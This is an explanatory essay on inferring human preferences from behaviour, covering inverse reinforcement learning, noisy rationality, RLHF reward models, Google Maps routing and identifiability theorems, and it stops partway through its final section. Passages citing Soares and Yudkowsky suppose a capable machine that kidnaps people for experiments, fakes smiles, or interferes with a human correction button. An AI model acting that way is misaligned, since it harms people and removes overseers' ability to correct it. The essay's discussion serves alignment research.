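# Choosing the rules for inferring human preferences from behaviour

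## What is involved in inferring preferences from behaviour?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want by observing what they do. Economists, for example, estimate what workers value in a job by looking at which offers they accept. Designers of AI systems took up the method because many goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a properly cleaned table or a helpful answer, but a machine can learn from records of people cleaning tables and choosing between answers. These records show only behaviour, so someone has to supply a rule for inferring wants from it. If the rule is bad, the inferences will be bad too, and collecting more records won't fix them.

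Whenever an episode of her television series ends in the evening, Ana either starts another or goes to bed. Those are her two *actions*. The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on her choice, such as the hour, how tired she is and whether she works tomorrow. A *policy* describes what an agent does in every state, so Ana's might give the probability that she starts another episode in each one. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action to represent how good it is for someone.

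Tonight's choice changes tomorrow's state, so what is best for Ana depends on later rewards as well as tonight's. *Discounting* sets how much those later rewards count. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the value of a course of action is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose watching another episode gives Ana a reward of 1 tonight and a reward of −1.05 tomorrow, because she will be tired. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's reward counts as −0.945, and watching is slightly better than going to bed. With γ = 0.99, it counts as about −1.04, and going to bed is better.

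In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function, and the machine finds by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as it can. This works badly for a task like scrambling an egg, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of economic and machine-learning work on preference inference, notes that it suits chess well, since a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

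### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), as the problem of extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". They wanted to use it to explain how people and animals behave and to build machines that behave well. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's explainer on their paper, gives the example of a self-driving car. An engineer who wrote the reward by hand would have to list everything that matters on a road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. With IRL, the engineer records people driving and uses an algorithm to work out how much each thing matters. Revealed preference, a closely related idea in economics, treats a person's choices as evidence of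 what the person prefers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) develops IRL from that idea.

Ng and Russell saw that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything anyone does. To choose among the reward functions that fit, they added heuristics that are sensible but do not come from the data. Their algorithms favour reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and those that give small rewards in few places.

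Assuming that behaviour is optimal causes a separate difficulty. Suppose Ana watches another episode on 80 evenings out of 100 and goes to bed on the other 20, and the evenings look alike to an observer. An observer who assumes she always takes the best action must conclude that she is exactly indifferent between watching and sleeping. Hardly anyone would conclude that about a person who watches four times out of five. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as a problem for later work.

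### Noisy rationality

The usual repair is to assume that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best one. *Noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, makes this exact:

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, u(a) is that option's value to the person, including its discounted consequences, and the sum runs over every option b. β measures how reliably the person chooses options with higher value. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability of taking the best option approaches 1. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, the person takes it 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

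The formula can be justified in more than one way, depending on what the noise is taken to be. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives it in two ways. In the economists' account, each option carries a bonus that changes from one occasion to the next and that only the person can see. The person always takes the option with the highest total value, including the bonus. If the bonuses follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the observer sees exactly the probabilities above. In the account more common in machine learning, the person gets some extra reward for being unpredictable and so mixes the options deliberately. Kang proves that the two accounts imply the same choices in every state, so no record of choices can show which is right. Rawat and Rust describe another account, Bayesian IRL, which treats departures from the best option as errors. The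 same formula could therefore describe Ana's 20 early nights as good decisions on evenings when she was unusually tired, as a taste for variety, or as slips.

For sequences of choices, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also leads to noisily rational choice. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular version of IRL at the time.

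The same formula is now used much more widely because of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model against a score learned from people's ratings or comparisons of outputs. Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a *reward model*, the learned scoring function, to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and the one that deals most directly with what people like.

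To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a person prefers i is

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The middle expression is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rᵢ) gives the expression on the right, which depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates the formula with the binary logit model that economists fit to yes-or-no decisions. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, but the *Survey* notes that it can work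 poorly when the people comparing the options want different things.

### What Ana's evenings yield

With two options, the formula also runs in reverse. The odds of watching against going to bed equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of watching minus the value of bed. Taking logarithms,

gap = (1/β) × ln(P(watch) / P(bed))

Ana watches on 80 evenings and goes to bed on 20, so the odds of watching are 4 to 1. With β = 1, the gap in favour of watching is ln 4, or about 1.39. If 80 of 100 raters preferred one chatbot answer to another, the scores that best fit that pair would also differ by about 1.39.

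The estimate of 1.39 depends on the analyst's choice of β as well as on the observed evenings. The gap would be 0.69 if β were 2, and 2.77 if β were 0.5. If the analyst assumed perfect rationality, as in the original version of IRL, the gap would be zero. The estimate is also subject to ordinary sampling error. With 100 evenings, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.9. Ten thousand evenings with the same split would shrink that interval to a tenth of its width, but β would still be the value the analyst assumed.

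Because β and u appear in the formula only as a product, β only sets the unit of measurement for one person in one kind of situation. When an analyst compares situations, differences in β matter. Suppose Ana chooses carelessly at midnight (β = 0.5) and carefully at noon (β = 2). An 80–20 split at midnight then reflects a gap in u four times as large as the same split at noon, but an analyst who uses β = 1 for both will infer that the gaps are equal.

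A *meta-rule* is the rule that turns observations of people into a statement of what they want. In Ana's case, it treats the 100 evenings as repetitions of one situation, takes watching and going to bed as the only options, assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, and gives the resulting gap as what Ana wants. Noisy rationality with β = 1 is the *human model* here, the part of the meta-rule that describes how a person's wants and beliefs produce behaviour. Someone chose each part of the meta-rule, and the figure of 1.39 depends on all of them.

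### Predicting Ana and knowing what Ana wants

None of this matters much to someone who only needs to predict what Ana will do, because every value of β above zero, with its matching gap, gives the same forecast of 80%. An analyst could fit the policy directly to the record without inferring what Ana wants, a method known in machine learning as imitation learning. Rawat and Rust point out that this method doesn't assume the person acts well.

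Inferring a reward function is worthwhile when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and so has little history from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want and used the estimates to simulate tax rates the country had never tried.

But a reward function can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust show that an analyst can always take the logarithm of each action's observed probability and call that the reward. Under noisy rationality, this invented reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. For Ana, it attributes the whole gap of 1.39 to tonight's enjoyment and none to tomorrow. Suppose she actually enjoys watching by 2 units more than going to bed, but the prospect of a tired working day takes off 0.61. The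 two rewards give the same predictions for every night before work. On a Friday, with no work in the morning, the invented reward still gives an 80% chance that she watches, while the true one gives 88%.

To get around this, researchers usually fix some rewards by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who consume fiction in successive episodes, much as Ana does. Lee and colleagues assumed that quitting is worth exactly zero when it happens and leads to nothing further. This let them separate the pleasure of the current episode from the appeal of the next ones, and ask which episodes a publisher should give away free. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one gives wrong rewards even where the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

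A model that predicts Ana's Fridays correctly might still not have found what she wants. A good forecast is enough for a streaming service to sell advertising. But a home assistant that decides whether to start the next episode or dim the lights is acting on Ana's behalf, so it needs to know what she wants, and her record could look the same whether she enjoyed most of her late nights or regretted them. Some researchers claim no more than a forecast. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which fits rewards to households' power use, describes those rewards as a compact representation of how the households consume electricity, rather than "a direct psychological measure of household preferences".

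### A rule that works: routes in Google Maps

In a narrow domain, a simple rule can do very well. Rawat and Rust give the example of Google Maps, where IRL on 110 million trips produced a reward function with 360 million parameters and, in their summary, improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the work. A state is a stretch of road, an action is a move onto the next stretch, and the reward function gives each stretch a number. Training adjusts these numbers until the routes predicted by the human model resemble those people took. The planner then suggests the route with the highest total.

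The study measures quality by the share of suggested routes that exactly match the route travelled. The baseline was a planner that used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% figure is for mopeds, scooters and similar vehicles, for which the researchers had no worldwide data, so only the 16% figure is global.

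The choice of human model affected the accuracy of the suggested routes. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, the researchers fitted the same large reward function under several assumptions about drivers. When they assumed that drivers always take the best route, the suggestions matched 46.8% of car trips. Three versions of noisy rationality each reached about 50%. The best of them assumes that drivers weigh all the possibilities for a limited number of steps ahead and then follow the best route from there, which the researchers suggest may be closer to how people plan.

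Route-finding is an easier case, though, because a traveller who asks for directions has already stated the main goal, and only the manner of getting there is left to infer. Ana has not stated a goal. The researchers could also score each human model against 360,000 trips kept out of training, from the nine metropolitan areas, because the aim was to match what travellers do. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so the app's suggestions probably influenced even this standard.

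The researchers still had to make some choices that the trip data could not settle. They picked the setting that serves as β from a short list. They also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which is reasonable for most journeys but wrong for drives taken for pleasure. They concede that even after this cleaning, the system will still learn some rewards that "do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

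One of the learned rewards clearly corrects a mistake in the map rather than representing a preference. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map had marked as private because of a large gate. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it while Google Maps was sending people on a longer detour. IRL compensated by placing a large positive reward on that stretch of road, which improved the directions.

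## Why does learning values leave a specification problem?

Most goals are harder to state than a destination typed into Google Maps. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2016) imagines a very capable machine told to cure cancer. The instruction leaves it free to steal resources, fill the countryside with robotic laboratories and kidnap people to experiment on. Its designers could forbid those three things, but they would still have to think of everything else people would mind.

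Designers who tried to write down everything people value would probably miss something, because people care about many different things. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena that includes knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another. A machine built only to maximise happiness might give people some freedom if that made them happier, but it could produce more happiness by putting wires into the pleasure centres of their brains. If the designers ruled that out, the machine might put people in a pleasant simulation, and the designers would then have to explain why it matters that friends are real.

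A machine that learns values from behaviour still needs a meta-rule, because behaviour comes without labels. Nobody can write a rule by hand that picks out photographs of cats, but machines can learn to do it from examples that people have labelled. Ana's record shows only what she did, with no labels to separate the evenings that went as she wanted from the ones that were mistakes.

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah uses the term *specification problem* for the task of defining what an AI system should do, as distinct from getting a system to do it. Learning values from data is one proposed solution. It is appealing because the short instruction "whatever these people want" replaces an enormous list. A commenter on Shah's essay objected that the instruction only looks short, because someone still has to specify what counts as a person, what to do when a person is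 inconsistent, and how to interpret people's behaviour or brain activity. Shah agreed with most of this.

A designer could try to have the machine learn the meta-rule too, but someone would then have to supply a further rule for telling good meta-rules from bad ones. Spizzirri (2025) describes a similar regress in *The Specification Trap*. If people's values conflict, a designer might appeal to their preferences about how to settle such conflicts, but those preferences can conflict as well. Spizzirri concludes that the regress either goes on forever or ends in an arbitrary choice. It does have to end in a choice, but the choice need not be arbitrary, since a designer may have good reasons for choosing one rule over another even if those reasons don't come from data.

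### Could the rule be simple?

In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that a program for finding people's values can be simpler than the values themselves. In some sense, all the complexity of those values is already in people's brains, so a program that can examine people needn't contain it. Similarly, the instruction "copy every book in this library" is far shorter than the books.

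Yudkowsky concedes that such a program could, in principle, be short, but in 2017 nobody knew what to put in it. According to Yudkowsky, nobody had proposed even a rough sketch of code that would solve the problem in principle, either for human values in general or for a single task. His example of a single task is ambitious: invent molecular nanotechnology, use it to make one strawberry, and then stop, with as few side effects as possible.

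The simple rules that come to mind tend to work only on a small scale. "Something good happened if the people smiled" might work for a weak machine in a laboratory, but a powerful one could find ways to produce smiles without anything good happening. A button for people to press when something goes wrong doesn't help if they notice the problem too late or the machine interferes with the button. Yudkowsky also did not know of a workable proposal for getting a machine to learn the rule.

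Yudkowsky's argument rests on a lack of proposals, and he does not prove that a good rule is impossible. At least one person, June Ku, has tried to supply the missing program by developing and programming a formal theory called MetaEthical.AI. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the theory, which starts from a mathematical model of the world and the adult brains in it, and finds the decision procedure that best fits each brain. It then works out what each brain would want if it made "more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value", and combines the results into a single goal.

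Ku's proposal needs a model of a brain as input, and nobody has a suitable one. Even with one, Ku has to define which decisions are better and which influences are distortions, and a mistake in those definitions would carry through to the goal. Still, the claim that nobody has anything to offer seems too strong, given how specific the proposal is.

### The easy goal inference problem

Some of these difficulties are practical. Computers are slow, brains are hard to inspect, and nobody has watched Ana for long. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) removes the practical difficulties by supposing that computation is unlimited and that the machine has a person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining problem is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that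 human wants".

Ana's table would cover situations she never faced and include her answer to every question anyone could ask her. Christiano called this version of the problem easy because it assumes such a table, which no engineer will ever have. But he considered even this version "wide open", and thought it would be very tough to solve even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

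The table is so little help because it records only what Ana would do. An assistant that copied it perfectly would start the next episode on 80 evenings out of 100. If Ana's early nights are slips, the assistant should start an episode every evening, and if her late nights are slips, it should never start one. To make better choices for her than she makes herself, the assistant has to depart from the table where her choices are slips, and the table doesn't show which ones are.

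More accurate prediction can't identify Ana's mistakes either. In most of machine learning, the better model is the one that predicts more accurately, but no model can predict Ana more accurately than her own table. The designer needs a theory of mistakes, which says which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to throw out. For Christiano, this theory is "the main affair". He expected AI to become fairly good at predicting people and matching experts anyway, so he wanted to know what else would be necessary.

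The theories of mistakes then in use were very simple. Most added random noise to good decisions, as noisy rationality does. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to infer. He doubts that a full account of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a full account of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly describes the true relationship between preferences and behaviour as much more complex than any model in current use.

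Asking Ana, whose answers are already in the table, would still require an assumption about which things people can get wrong. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter proposed a version of this in which the machine first learns how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, and then learns their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this proposal has its own theory of mistakes, in which people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. Shah thought it better than most such theories and said that it could work, but someone still has to build it in as an assumption. The commenter also admitted to almost certainly being mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

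Asking also requires some idea of what to ask. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so someone has to choose a tiny subset. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, an interviewer might ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind. But the interviewer must already understand integrity to know that those cases would reveal it.

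### Ana's evenings under other rules

With β = 1, noisy rationality put the value of watching 1.39 above the value of going to bed. This assumes that Ana gives tomorrow's tiredness its proper weight. Suppose instead that she gives it only half. Call the pleasure of another episode w and the cost of a tired day c, and ignore the discount factor to keep the arithmetic simple. Her choices now depend on w − 0.5c, and the record still fixes that quantity at 1.39. If w is 3, then

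3 − 0.5c = 1.39, so c ≈ 3.22

With the cost at full weight, the value of watching minus the value of going to bed is 3 − 3.22 = −0.22. Ana would be slightly better off going to bed, so she makes the wrong choice on most evenings.

A stranger possibility is that Ana tends to choose whatever is worse for her. This puts a minus sign in front of every value in the formula for noisy rationality, which turns 1.39 into −1.39.

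| Assumption about how Ana chooses | Forecast that she watches | Value of watching minus value of bed |
|---|---|---|
| She usually takes the better option | 80% | 1.39 |
| She does so, but gives tomorrow's cost half its weight (w = 3) | 80% | −0.22 |
| She usually takes the worse option | 80% | −1.39 |

Ana's record is perfectly consistent with her aiming at what is bad for her. Almost everyone would reject that explanation, but they would do so because of what they know about people in general. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* claims more generally that, without strong assumptions about rationality, an observer can attribute any values to anyone, and there is a theorem with a similar conclusion.

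The idea that Ana neglects tomorrow is much harder to dismiss, and more records would only partly settle it. On Fridays, with no work the next day, her choices depend on w alone. If she watches on about 95% of Fridays, w must be about 3. This matters because with w = 2 the same calculation would favour watching by 0.78. But her work nights fit a cost of 3.22 at half weight, which would make her better off in bed, exactly as well as a cost of 1.61 at full weight, which would make her better off watching.

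Other kinds of behaviour might help, but they can be ambiguous too. Perhaps Ana sets a timer every morning to turn the television off at ten, and overrides it every night. She could be neglecting tomorrow when she has an episode to watch, or being too strict with herself in the mornings. Even with a complete table showing both the timer and the override, the designer would still have to decide which one reflects her preferences.

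In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans ran a calculation of this kind for an imaginary procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. They fixed the unpleasantness of the work at 1 unit and used two models of human behaviour to infer how much Alice cares about finishing. One model assumed noisy rationality with an unknown amount of noise. After Alice had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because under this model heavy noise now accounted for all her behaviour.

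The other model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. This is encouraging, since a better human model prevented a bad inference from the same nine days. But it did so because Steinhardt and Evans had already thought of procrastination and decided to count it as a bias.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that such decisions can always come from a better model of behaviour. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he would do in many circumstances. Many people would still say that he is addicted and doesn't value it, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans think people base this judgement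 on their experience of addiction and their insight into what others value, and that it is hard to turn into a formal assumption. If someone disagreed with them about Bob, more data on his smoking would not resolve the disagreement.

An analyst could try to avoid trouble by assuming less, but would then learn less about the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what is best. It assumes only that the person's average *regret*, the value lost by not following the best policy, shrinks towards zero over time. In general, this reveals which action the person prefers in each state and nothing else about their preferences. An analyst who observed Ana learning in this way might discover that she prefers watching, but not by how much, and so could not say whether an early meeting should change the answer. Even this modest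 assumption rules out a lasting habit of neglecting tomorrow, because a person with such a habit would keep losing value.

### How far simple rules reach

Christiano accepts that simple theories of mistakes work well enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. In Google Maps, even assuming perfect rationality worked nearly as well as assuming noisy rationality, which supports his view. He doesn't expect simple theories to work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

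One reason for the difference is how much people know. Steinhardt and Evans note that an analyst can safely assume that someone choosing a favourite photograph from a display has all the relevant information. But if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. People who make decisions about a city often act on similarly mistaken beliefs, and they may not discover the mistake for years.

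Values are also harder to infer when people pursue long-term goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on dull work to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could score worse if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to that goal. A designer who picks the more accurate model would then pick the wrong values. Short tasks, such as a half-hour drive across town, leave much less room for this mistake.

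In a narrow domain, designers can also improve a poor theory as they go. Shah argues in an introduction to Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a handwritten list of biases will be incomplete and inaccurate, but will do better than assuming that people are perfect, and that designers can correct it as they notice failures. This works best when failures appear quickly, do little harm and are easy to see.

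Christiano thinks narrow learning could go further than its critics suppose. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he describes an assistant that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. It makes only changes that people would reliably recognise as improvements. The worry is that users will eventually want a sufficiently clever machine to make long-term plans much better than people can make. Christiano replies that some useful goals are fairly clear even when ultimate values are not. People generally want to stay in control of their machines, to have resources and to understand better what they want. A machine could apply its full abilities to goals like these if it had learned a sound idea of what "control" means. He expects this would make the larger problem considerably easier, but says the connection is poorly understood.

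Since these arguments first appeared, language models have made the narrow problem look much more manageable. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and could say which were which when asked. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) adds that people can now tell a machine what they want in plain English. A language model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, so nobody has to define it in code. The essay describes getting values into a machine as partly solved, and lists choosing the values among the remaining problems.

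This is a good answer to the difficulty of writing values down, and it also supplies a kind of theory of mistakes. A language model given a description of Ana's evenings could draw on what people have written about staying up too late, and might well predict that she regrets some of them. But Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person, and Christiano's problem arises when a machine is supposed to do better than that. People also disagree about late nights and cigarettes, so their writing contains many theories of mistakes. When developers choose which texts and ratings to train a model on, they influence which of those theories it will apply to Ana, even if they have never considered the question.

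## Can enough data and simplicity fix the rule?

Behaviour does not fully determine a person's reward function, even when the person makes no mistakes and the analyst has the right human model. Researchers can close that gap in several ways, such as by observing the person in more varied situations. When the human model is also unknown, neither more data nor a preference for the simplest explanation that fits is enough.

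### What a rational person's choices leave open

Suppose Ana is either rested or tired each evening. If she watches another episode, she will be tired the next evening, and if she goes to bed, she will be rested. Her discount factor γ is 0.9, and she chooses by noisy rationality with β = 1. Here are two reward functions she might have.

| State and action | First reward function | Second reward function |
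|---|---|---|
| Rested, watch | 2 | −0.7 |
| Rested, bed | 0 | 0 |
| Tired, watch | 1 | 1.3 |
| Tired, bed | 0 | 3 |

With the first, Ana enjoys watching, especially when she is rested, and is neutral about going to bed. With the second, she slightly dislikes watching when rested, and most likes going to bed when tired. Both imply exactly the same behaviour, with Ana watching on about 80% of rested evenings and 59% of tired ones.

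The second reward function comes from the first by *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number h(s) for each state s, called its potential, and replace every reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next evening's state and E averages over the possible next states. In the table, h is 0 for rested and −3 for tired. Whatever this formula adds for reaching tomorrow's state, it takes away again tomorrow, once discounting is included. Over a long run of evenings everything cancels except −h for the first evening's state, which Ana cannot change. No plan gains on any other.

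Designers often add rewards to help a machine learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one kind of addition, called shaping, never changes which policies are optimal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not either. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards might change the optimal policies. For noisy rationality with a fixed β, Kang gives a matching theorem that two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for things that never happen cannot be determined either.

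More evenings of data would not help, because there are more unknown rewards than free probabilities to infer them from. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards. The |A| choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only |S|(|A| − 1) of them are free to vary, as Rawat and Rust point out. Ana's case has four rewards and two free probabilities, and more evenings would only measure those two more precisely. The shortfall is always |S|, one number per state, and the potential h supplies those numbers. The reward function that an analyst can construct by taking the logarithm of each observed probability belongs to the same family. Its potential is the total value that Ana expects from each state onwards.

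As long as nothing changed, an assistant would give Ana equally good advice with either reward function. But suppose she takes a job with a late start, so that watching no longer leaves her tired. Under the first reward function she would watch on 88% of evenings, and under the second on 33%. An assistant that had learned the first would start the next episode for her, while one that had learned the second would dim the lights.

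### Narrowing it down

An analyst can supply the missing numbers by fixing the reward of one action in every state, as Lee and colleagues did with quitting a story. If going to bed is worth zero whether Ana is rested or tired, only the first reward function in the table remains. Kang proves that this always works when the analyst also knows the discount factor and what each action leads to. The choice probabilities give the differences between the actions' values, and the fixed reward sets their level. Kang calls fixing the reward a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't rule out any behaviour. But it still leads to the wrong prediction about the late-start job if Ana enjoys going to bed tired.

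Watching Ana in a second environment is better, because it replaces an assumption with evidence. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments fix the reward function up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. A few weeks of late starts would separate 88% from 33%. However, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that how much an environment reveals depends on the trade-offs it makes possible. It gives an example of two environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second may fail in the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) provides a general framework for working out what different kinds of data can determine when combined.

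Other methods restrict the form of the reward function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy, and chooses among them by assuming that the true one has few non-zero entries or a simple overall pattern. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from a machine's, and is designed to learn the reward and the potential as separate parts. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu and colleagues (2018) tested it on a simulated four-legged ant with two of its legs disabled. An ant trained on the separated reward learned to crawl, while one trained by a method that doesn't separate the two parts failed completely.

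Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only if the reward depends on the state alone, the outcome of every action is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact balance between the classifier and the machine. These conditions are demanding, and if any of them fails, the ambiguity comes back.

The analyst may also not know what the person believes. Rawat and Rust count roughly |S|²|A| further unknowns for beliefs about what each action leads to. When the goal is obvious enough, the analyst can assume it and infer the beliefs instead. In a study Rawat and Rust cite, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve, and used where the players served to infer what they believed about their chances. But usually the analyst is trying to infer the goal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research,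 warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a commuter who takes a slow bus because she has never heard of the new train line could appear to prefer buses.

This ordinary ambiguity is manageable. Varied data reduces it, and Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. But both remedies require knowing how Ana turns her wants into choices.

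### When the human model is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone cannot separate Ana's wants from her biases, even if we try to learn both together. Rohin Shah, introducing an informal version of the argument by Armstrong, says this cannot be done "without more assumptions."

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, and such a pair is a *decomposition* of the policy.

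Ana's planner determines what she would do under any reward function, whether she wanted to stay up all night, only to sleep, or something else. She has only one reward function, so her behaviour shows only what the planner does with that input, and the observer doesn't know which input it is.

Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume that the machine already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

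To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Observing π therefore doesn't restrict R at all and restricts p very little.

This is why a second environment no longer solves the problem. A complete policy already covers the late-start job, and the planner in the proof returns that behaviour too. A second environment helped earlier because the analyst held the planner fixed, at noisy rationality with β = 1, and could check which rewards fitted both sets of choices.

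Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. It also has a plain statistical form. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy, an analyst has to add up over all the planners Ana might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

P(p) is the probability that the analyst gives each planner before looking at any behaviour. The sum cannot be computed without it.

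### What ignorance could cost

A machine that knows nothing about R could still try to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a limit on how well this can work from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a machine whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of following π when the true reward function is R. Then for every policy π,

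max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

To see why, let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn under a reward function R, and let V be what the machine's policy earns under R. If R is the true reward function, the machine's regret is M − V. If the true reward function is −R, the best policy earns −m and the machine earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R, and choosing the R that makes it largest gives the theorem.

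Suppose starting another episode for Ana is worth either 1 or −1, and going to bed is worth the opposite. A machine that always starts another episode could lose 2. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly proves that when the set of possible reward functions is broad enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case.

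These are worst cases over a set that includes reward functions nobody believes in, so they don't predict what a real assistant would lose. They also no longer hold once a designer can exclude −R. Mathematicians usually get around this kind of result, known as a *no free lunch theorem*, by assuming that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is interesting mainly for its argument that this assumption doesn't solve the problem for preferences.

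### Three degenerate decompositions

The argument starts from three decompositions that fit any policy but do not describe any real person. It applies to policies without randomness, so we suppose that Ana always watches when she is rested and always goes to bed when she is tired. We call this policy π.

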